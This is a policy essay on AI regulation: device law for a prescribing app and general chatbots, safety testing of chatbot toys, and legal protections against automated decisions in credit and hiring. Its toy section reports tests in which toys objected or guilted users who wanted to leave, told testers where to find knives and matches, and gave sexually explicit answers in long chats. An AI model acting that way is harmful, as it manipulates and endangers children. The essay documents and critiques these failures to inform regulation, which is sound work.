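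The app's narrow purpose probably protects patients more than the reviews do. An app that can choose only from a few creams cannot prescribe an opioid, however badly it fails. Without that kind of risk, 500 patients may be a reasonable test, but they would be far too few for an app that could prescribe any drug, because its worst errors could kill people.

Utah's approval does not settle whether the app complies with federal device law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes only state rules, for twelve months, and does not endorse the technology. The company must obtain any federal permission it needs and cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app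 is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA needed to review it before the pilot began.

American states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, but an app that prescribes drugs resembles both a doctor and a device. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah's Doctronic pilot in effect gave a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The FDA may have trouble setting such standards because some lawyers question its authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

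### Chatbots with no medical purpose

Nolla's app has a stated use. Someone with acne can also send a photograph to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what to put on their skin. The chatbot may name a disease and a drug, but if its developer sells it as an assistant for everything, it may have no intended medical purpose and so fall outside device law. Nobody has to check its first 100 answers, even though it can discuss far more diseases than the app.

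Under EU law, software is a medical device if its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The preamble to the Medical Device Regulation adds that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), decided under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that equipment for recording electrical signals from the brain was a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose.

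The same model can therefore be used in both a regulated product and an unregulated one. Prof. Valmed helps doctors make decisions by searching guidelines and research with a version of ChatGPT. In 2025 it became the first product based on a language model to get a CE mark as a class IIb device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* A doctor who asks ordinary ChatGPT the same question is using a product that has had no such assessment.

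American law also depends on intended use, but Congress has excluded some software with a medical use. A program that advises health professionals can be exempt if they can independently review the basis for its advice, unless it analyses medical images. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is also exempt. A chatbot that advises patients cannot use the exemption for software that advises professionals, so its status depends mainly on what its developer intends it to do. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

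A developer cannot avoid either law by adding "this is not medical advice" to each answer. European regulators look at a maker's advertising as well as its instructions, and the FDA can also consider the circumstances in which a company distributes its product. A company that advertised its chatbot as a way to get a diagnosis would face legal trouble in both Europe and the United States. A company faces much less legal risk if it says nothing about medicine, even if it knows that many of its users ask about their symptoms.

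Lawmakers could close the gap by treating every chatbot that answers medical questions as a device. The maker would then need evidence for each disease and patient group, and would probably find it cheaper to make the chatbot refuse medical questions. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) suggests what patients might lose. In a study published in *Science* in October, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

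These results don't show that a general chatbot would do as well with a worried person who leaves out an important symptom. Microsoft built MAI-DxO for diagnosis, so device law would already apply to a company that sold it for that purpose. The study therefore supports a fast approval process for such systems at least as strongly as it supports leaving chatbots unregulated. But it also suggests that refusal could do harm, especially to people who would otherwise see no doctor.

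The FDA is reconsidering its approach, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The FDA's paper proposes assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Nolla's app would score high on independence and low on seriousness, while a program that suggests cancer treatments to a specialist would do the reverse.

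This scheme ranks devices by risk but doesn't define what counts as a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supports the two measures but wants the scheme to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. A general chatbot that tells a patient to stop taking a heart drug could then escape review, however serious the error.

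Regulators could instead apply device law to particular functions of a chatbot, whatever its developer says it is for. A chatbot could still explain what a drug is for without approval, as a medical encyclopaedia can, but it would need approval to read an uploaded scan or tell a named patient what dose to take. Developers could then test those functions on a random sample of real conversations, which they already have, and switch off any function that failed without making the chatbot refuse every question about health. The EU and the US would probably both need to change their definitions of a device, which still depend on what the maker intends.

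## Making AI toys safe for children

A developer can keep a general chatbot out of medical device law by giving it no medical purpose. But a company that puts the same chatbot inside a teddy bear is clearly selling a toy, so toy safety law applies. Legislators wrote that law for dangers in the object itself, such as a loose eye that a baby could choke on.

American laboratories check for small parts with a cylinder 31.7 mm wide, roughly the size of a young child's throat. A toy for children under three fails if it, or any piece that breaks off in testing, fits inside. To check flammability, they time how fast a flame travels along the toy, and the limit is a tenth of an inch per second. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, gives the main chemical limits. A toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead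 and 0.1% of each of eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic.

These are the kind of product-specific rules that work best, because a laboratory can test one bear and learn a lot about the next million from the same factory. They also catch offenders. In the first half of 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued 498 violation notices for shipments of toys, including 65 for too much lead and 48 for phthalates.

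A talking bear can pass all of these tests whatever its chatbot says, because the chatbot doesn't affect the bear's fur or stuffing. Older talking toys were easier to check. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so an inspector could in principle have read them all. A toy that runs on a language model generates new replies, may answer the same question differently each time, and can change after the sale when the company updates its software.

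### What the testers heard

For the 2025 report, PIRG's researchers bought four toys: Kumma, a bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the AI model of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Robot MINI, which could not stay online long enough to test. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, brought up sex, drugs and violence, and told each toy that they had to leave. Some conversations were brief, and others lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

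| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects | Located plastic bags, refused most other questions | Located plastic bags and matches, refused most other questions | Located knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Adult topics, short chat | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Adult topics, long chat | Kept to its limits | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
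| User wants to leave | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected | Said goodbye |

In the long chats, Kumma discussed a sexual topic that a researcher had mentioned, then introduced others. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, so these conversations are weak evidence about ordinary play. The question about knives is a more realistic test, because any four-year-old could ask it.

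FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after OpenAI suspended it, and changed one of them, Kumma, following an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). The changes seem to have worked. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. A plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after PIRG's 2025 tests.

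NBC News tested more toys that autumn, including a plush cat that its maker, Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay" by children aged three and up. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat described massacres and defined gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores.

Testers disagree on what counts as a good result. *AI Toys* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, reviewed Miko 3 and two other toys and rated the category's overall risk "unacceptable", partly because their design creates emotional attachment. Miko told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent guardrails. Both findings may be right, since a toy can refuse every question about knives and still make a child too attached to it. Miko also cited its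 own benchmarks, on which it outperforms general-purpose models in child safety, though this is a modest achievement because those models are not built for five-year-olds.

### What existing law can reach

The CPSC has no test for what a toy says. It can act against a product defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, which might include a toy bear explaining how to strike a match, but a bear talking about sex doesn't cause injury in the usual sense. Virtually all American recalls are voluntary in any case. A separate federal law on children's privacy requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. It covers recordings of the child but not the toy's replies. Members of Congress have introduced a bill on AI toys, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

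The EU has gone further, at least in law. Its Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025, extends toy safety to children's mental health, which makers of digital toys will have to consider in their pre-sale safety assessments. But the regulation sets no limits for mental harm comparable to those it sets for chemicals, and it will not apply until August 2030. It leaves most of the rules on AI to the AI Act.

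Toys remain directly under the AI Act, with the high-risk requirements due in August 2028. It is unclear whether every chatbot toy will count as high-risk, because a maker could argue that the chatbot is there for fun and is not a safety component. But the Act also covers components whose failure would endanger someone, which arguably includes a chatbot that tells a child where to find matches. A toy that makes a child miserable at bedtime is harder to classify. For a toy to count as high-risk, toy law must also provide for an outside check, but it lets many makers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a toy does count, its maker will need an outside assessment until the AI Act's own standards are ready.

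One part of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a toy that urged a child to climb out of a window, but probably not one that sulked when the child left.

### Four requirements a legislature could write

"Safe for a child to talk to" is a broad safety goal. A drafter who wanted something an inspector could check might replace it with these rules:

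1. The toy must not help a child find or use any object on a published list, or describe sex or graphic violence.
2. It must keep to the first rule for as long as a conversation can last.
3. When a child says goodbye, its next reply must end the conversation without asking the child to stay.
4. It must record sound or take pictures only while someone is deliberately using it.

An inspector would test the first rule by asking about each object many times. A toy that gives the location of the knives in one reply out of 20 will pass a single question 95% of the time, but an inspector who asks 60 times has about a 95% chance of catching it. The inspector would have to speak the questions, preferably in a child's voice, because a typed test can't reveal what the toy mishears. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players of 17 and over, and began to talk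 about the game. The rule also needs to cover half-refusals, because Kumma told researchers to ask an adult for help with knives and mentioned the kitchen drawer in the same reply.

A maker could pass the test by training the toy on the published list of objects, and the toy might then refuse to discuss knives but help a child find drain cleaner. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping some of the objects secret. Accounting for age is harder. Curio markets Grok for ages three to twelve, and an account of a massacre that would terrify a three-year-old might belong in a twelve-year-old's history lesson. Toy law already sets stricter rules for small parts in toys for children under three, so a legislature could require a separate test for each age setting. But some topics have no single right answer at any age. All three toys in PIRG's 2025 tests would discuss religion, at least briefly, and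 parents disagree about whether they should. The law could let parents decide through a parental control.

The second rule takes longer to test. Sixty one-hour conversations that gradually lead to a forbidden topic would occupy one toy for 60 hours, though a laboratory could test several copies at once. A design rule would be quicker to check. If toys had to forget everything after a few exchanges, as Miko 3 mostly did in 2025, an inspector could test one in minutes by telling it a favourite colour and asking for it later. But such a toy would be duller, and the rule wouldn't prevent a bad answer to the first question.

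The third rule is the easiest to test, since an inspector can say goodbye to the toy in fifty different ways. Miko 3 would have failed in 2025. It told one researcher that it would feel "very sad", and when another wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that PIRG found it less likely to protest in 2026 when users wanted to leave. A toy could pass this test and still keep a child coming back by other means. Miko 3, for example, also gave children "gems" for each day of use, which they could exchange for stickers.

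Many parents worry about children's attachment itself to AI toys, and nobody knows how to set a limit on it. Lead also harms children long before anyone notices symptoms, but researchers linked the amount of lead to the damage, and laboratories can measure that amount. AI toys are too new for long-term studies, so legislatures have no equivalent figure for the hours a child spends with an affectionate toy.

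To check the fourth rule, an inspector can leave the toy switched on in a room where people are talking and monitor what it sends over the network. Testing matters because a maker's description may be wrong. PIRG found in 2026 that the Ropet robotic pet took photographs of a researcher even in a mode that was supposed to prevent this. Even if a toy records only when it should, it sends those recordings to its maker, and probably to the company that runs the model. An inspector testing the toy can't see what those companies do with the recordings, so privacy regulators would have to check that separately.

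### When the fault is in the supplier's model

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A toy maker cannot retrain OpenAI's model to fix this, but it can filter the replies, end conversations early or switch to another model. FoloToy's improvement suggests that a small company can do enough, though not every company does, as Alilo's second failure shows.

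The supplier can act more quickly by cutting off the toy maker. OpenAI did that to FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings, even though the company told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations. Cutting off one company's models also leaves other companies' models available. Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page, and the toy's most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral. If a toy maker uses a model whose weights are public, there may be no supplier who can cut it off.

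OpenAI told PIRG that no one under 13 may use its models, yet it lets toy companies build products on those models if the companies keep minors safe. A letter to the Federal Trade Commission, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), questioned why OpenAI would agree to work with Mattel when it tells users that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers must use OpenAI's tools for detecting harmful content.

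It makes sense to make the toy maker responsible for testing, because it chooses the model, knows the age of the child and can stop selling the toy. The maker should test every model that a customer can select, and test again when a supplier changes the model. Suppliers need duties too, or they will have less reason to invest in safety. The law could at least require them to give notice of changes, and either make their child-safety tools compulsory for toys or refuse to supply toy makers.

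### A pause, and what happens when it ends

California has instead temporarily banned the manufacture and sale of chatbot toys for children. The state's SB 867 was proposed as a four-year pause covering children under 18, and became law on 10 September 2026 with the age lowered to 16. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on such toys for children of 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes such bans and would rather have the toys studied, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

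Some shops have moved faster than the law. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling the toys until independent tests show that they are safe. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, and said that brands must get its approval in advance. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how this approval would work. In Britain, 52 MPs and peers also want the toys off sale until they are proven safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). Such a ban would have no end point unless someone defined what counts as proof.

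A temporary ban on AI toys would do little harm. Chatbots may help children learn, and Murray and colleagues cite a study in which one improved results in primary-school English lessons, but few children will suffer from having a toy bear that doesn't talk. A ban on medical AI would do far more harm. The stronger argument for a pause is that companies had a year's warning. PIRG published its questions in November 2025, and a year later the panda and the bunny still failed the ones about knives. But this is an equally good argument for a compulsory test before sale, which would probably have kept both toys off the market and let the improved Kumma stay on it.

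The Californian ban is also poorly suited to some of the dangers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), it applies to toys with a "companion chatbot", defined as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The maker of a toy bear with no memory could argue that the definition excludes it, even though the bear could still tell a child where to find knives.

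Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to allow time to develop safety regulations, according to his office's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*. Yet the law does not require anyone to develop them, and it has no exemption for a university that wants to build a toy for a trial. If nothing else changes, chatbot toys will become legal again in 2031 with no new requirements. New York's lawmakers did better by pairing their ban with a task force on how the toys affect children's development, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes.

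A ban amounts to an admission that nobody has found a requirement for emotional attachment, and using the time for a few years of research would be reasonable. A regulator could start testing toys against rules on dangerous objects, goodbyes and recording now, without waiting for that research.

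## Protecting people from automated decisions

An inspector can hear a talking toy tell a child where to find matches, but when software helps a bank refuse a loan, the customer sees only the refusal. She may not know that the bank used software, which facts about her it relied on, or whether those facts were true. She has not been physically injured, and the software may work very well.

Suppose a lender's staff wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and new software cuts that to 50. The lender should switch if the only test is whether the software does better than people. But one of the 50 is a woman whose credit file contains somebody else's unpaid debt, and the lower error rate doesn't help her. She needs to find out about the debt, get it removed and have someone reconsider her application.

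The better average can also hide unfairness. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and the staff wrongly refused about 8% of each group. If 40 of the software's 50 wrongful refusals are of minority members, the lender can truthfully report fewer errors than before, even though the minority's chance of a wrongful refusal has risen to 20% while everyone else's has dropped to 1.25%.

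### What risk management leaves out

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has written the fullest argument against treating such wrongs only as risks. Her *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes how lawmakers in the United States and the EU converged on risk regulation, in which companies measure the harms of a technology, reduce them, and accept the rest in return for its benefits. She also recognizes why they did so, explaining in *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) that harms from AI are difficult to take to court because they often affect many people at once, are hard to trace to a cause, and may not have happened yet.

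She objects that risk regulation usually assumes people will use the technology, so a regulator asks how to make hiring software fairer but seldom asks whether an employer should use it at all. It also works best on harms that can be counted, such as deaths per million miles, and nobody has a way to measure the indignity of being judged by a system without being able to give your side.

Risk regulation can also make political choices look technical. An engineer who sets the cut-off for a credit score is deciding how many reliable people the bank will refuse for each default it avoids. Risk regulation also typically leaves injured people uncompensated. The woman with the wrong debt on her file gets nothing from the lender's impact assessment, and a regulator who relies on such documents loses the information lawsuits provide about what went wrong.

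Kaminski would keep risk regulation, but she thinks it should include outright bans and liability for harm. She mainly criticizes the light version, in which a company assesses its own impact. The argument is convincing for the woman with the wrong debt but less so for the minority applicants. Their sixteen-fold higher error rate shows up only when someone compares many cases, which risk regulators do well. A law that gave people only individual rights would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

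### Five protections compared

Legislatures have mostly chosen from five protections, which deal with different parts of the problem.

| Protection | What the person gets | What it can put right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge that software is involved | Nothing directly, but people need it to use their other rights | Everything, if nobody acts on it |
| Explanation | The main reasons and the data used | Wrong facts | Patterns across many people |
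| Human review | A second decision | Wrong facts, unusual circumstances | Errors that the reviewer also accepts |
| Bias audit | Nothing directly | Gaps between groups | Mistakes about individuals, and mistakes spread evenly |
| Ban on discrimination | A claim in court | Unfair treatment, and often unfair effects, by any method | Errors unrelated to a protected trait |

A ban on discrimination has one large advantage over the others because it needs no definition of AI. An American employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same statute whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a language model sorted them. In many cases the law also forbids disparate impact, which is when a practice harms one group much more than others without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim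 since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

But the ban would not help the woman with the wrong debt, since the mistake had nothing to do with her race or sex. And an applicant who suspects discrimination has to prove it, usually with data that the employer or its supplier holds.

### Article 22 and the credit scorers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, relies mainly on individual rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their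 own view and contest the outcome. The regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions.

The word "solely" gave companies an easy way to argue that the rule did not cover them. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and banks buy the score. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

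The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency would deny deciding anything and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. The ruling puts duties on the firm that produces the score because of how another firm uses it, which few of the product laws do. The phrase "draws strongly" limits the ruling's reach. A bank that nearly always refuses people with low scores meets the test, but one that treats the score as one factor among six may not, and applicants have little chance of finding out how much weight their bank gave it.

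On 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The agency could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

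An explanation such as "With two fewer late payments, you would have got the contract" helps someone who never paid late, because they learn which record to challenge. Someone who did pay late still can't tell from it whether two late payments should matter so much, or whether they count equally against everyone.

Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate a decision. The new wording would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made it. Britain, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act allows fully automated decisions in most cases if people are notified and can obtain human intervention, but it keeps the stricter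 rules for sensitive data such as health records. Both changes have some merit, since a ban protects nobody if companies can avoid it by adding an inattentive employee to the process. But they make the person who reviews the decision afterwards much more important.

### Whether human review corrects errors

People who review AI recommendations often follow them. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés with help from simulated AI. Working alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations were simulated and no jobs were at stake, so the exact figure may not carry over to real hiring.

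Poland's job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined the help they could get. Staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This is more likely to be because the clerks had little time and some worried about having to justify a change than because the software was nearly always right. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required of them. He fears that the policies make faulty software look acceptable and shift the blame to the staff who oversee it.

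The best evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the résumé screeners had only the résumé and the AI's assessment of it. Reviewers probably need evidence of their own, and enough time to look at it, before they can catch a machine's mistakes. Kaminski, drawing on earlier work with two colleagues, also lists poor training, badly designed screens and clumsy handoffs between machine and person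 as known weak points.

If people have to ask for a review, even a good reviewer sees few of the errors. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If one in five of the 50 asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, only five of the 50 get a fair result. Those five cases could still help the others. If all five people had taken parental leave, for example, the employer could check every rejected applicant with a similar gap in employment. A law would have to require that check, because a right to individual review doesn't make a company look beyond the person who complained.

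A regulator could also measure whether reviewers are paying attention by having a company slip 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal queue each month and report how many the reviewers caught. This catch rate would be more precise than a requirement that review be "meaningful", and it would be hard to defend a reviewer who approved all 50.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, uses audits to detect unfairness across groups. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the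 tool. Applicants may ask for another method of selection, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

The audit's main number is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is:

0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though any woman who sued could use that figure as evidence.

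A low ratio may be due to chance when a tool has assessed few people. A tool that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap as large as selecting 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women only about 2% of the time. With 25 of each, the same rates mean selecting ten men and six women, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. A high ratio can mislead too. The city lets several employers share an audit that pools their data. If one employer's tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, and another of the same size does the reverse, the pooled rates are both 32% and the ratio is 1.0, though each tool favors one sex. Small gaps also barely lower the ratio. The difference of about two percentage points between White and Black applicants in the audit of GPT-3.5-turbo would give a ratio of 0.95 if the rates were 40% and 38%. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability.

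These flaws have mattered less than the limits on who must do an audit. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside the résumé can decide that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone.

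For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other 95% did not necessarily break the law by not posting audits, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The paper coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair, but employers with worse results had a strong reason to decide that they were exempt.

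In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors identified 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A penalty of up to $1,500 a day is a weak deterrent when breaches are likely to go undetected. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has promised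 to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Better inspectors would help, but the city could also require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and, if it claims an exemption, to give the reason. The EU AI Act requires something similar of providers that consider their systems harmless. An employer could still lie, but failing to make the statement would itself be a violation, and an inspector could detect it without visiting the employer.

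### Colorado's act, repealed before it applied

Colorado first tried a much broader duty. Its AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" AI used for decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care, run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact every year and report algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general. This was close to the risk regulation that Kaminski had criticised a year earlier.

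Colorado's AI act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed both chambers by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

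The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although xAI's case could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It replaces the duty of care with rights for individuals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to give notice before using software that "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider.

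To prevent passive review, the legislature required reviewers to have training and the authority to overturn the decision, to consider the primary evidence, and not to "default to the system output". But a company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 50,000 people a year will probably argue that careful review is unreasonable for most of them, and the employers that automate the most would have the strongest argument.

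The law also no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) highlights. Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado, and the statute confirms that using software is no excuse. But companies no longer have to look for discrimination by running the comparison that would reveal a sixteen-fold gap in error rates. The people harmed by such a gap will each receive an accurate letter about their own case, which won't show them the gap.

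Some gaps come from the definitions. A tool that only summarises applications for a human reader is exempt if it produces no score, ranking or other inference that influences the outcome. Yet a summary that leaves out an applicant's degree can lead to her rejection just as a low score can. People can correct facts about themselves but have no right to correct a score or prediction, even though that may be what they most dispute.

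Companies will again have to judge whether the law covers them, but Colorado may avoid New York's mistake. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the outcome matched. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. A skilled recruiter who independently reached the same correct conclusion as the software would still trigger the presumption.

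That is true of any single case. But the recruiter could rebut the presumption by showing that she reviewed substantial information herself, and she is the one who knows what she looked at. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what a stranger was thinking. Given how easily the résumé screeners in Washington followed a biased AI, the draft seems right to put the burden of proof on the recruiter.

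California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, take the opposite approach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover software only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Where the rules apply, they are stronger than Colorado's, because a business must generally offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human. But a business can avoid the rules by adding such a reviewer. It can also skip the opt-out and appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business initially judges for itself whether its tool meets those two conditions.

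Colorado will have limited means of enforcing the new duties on banks, landlords, insurers and employers that use such software. Only the attorney general can act on breaches, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a breach before he sues. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

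### Mobley v. Workday

People who think software discriminated against them can still sue under older laws, and one American case will show how well that works. Derek Mobley says companies using screening software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday is not the employer, and the court found that it is not an employment agency either, because it does not recruit candidates. But the judge, Rita Lin, accepted that it could be liable as its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Like the SCHUFA ruling, this decision applies to the company that produces the score, and it rests on a 1960s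 statute that does not mention software.

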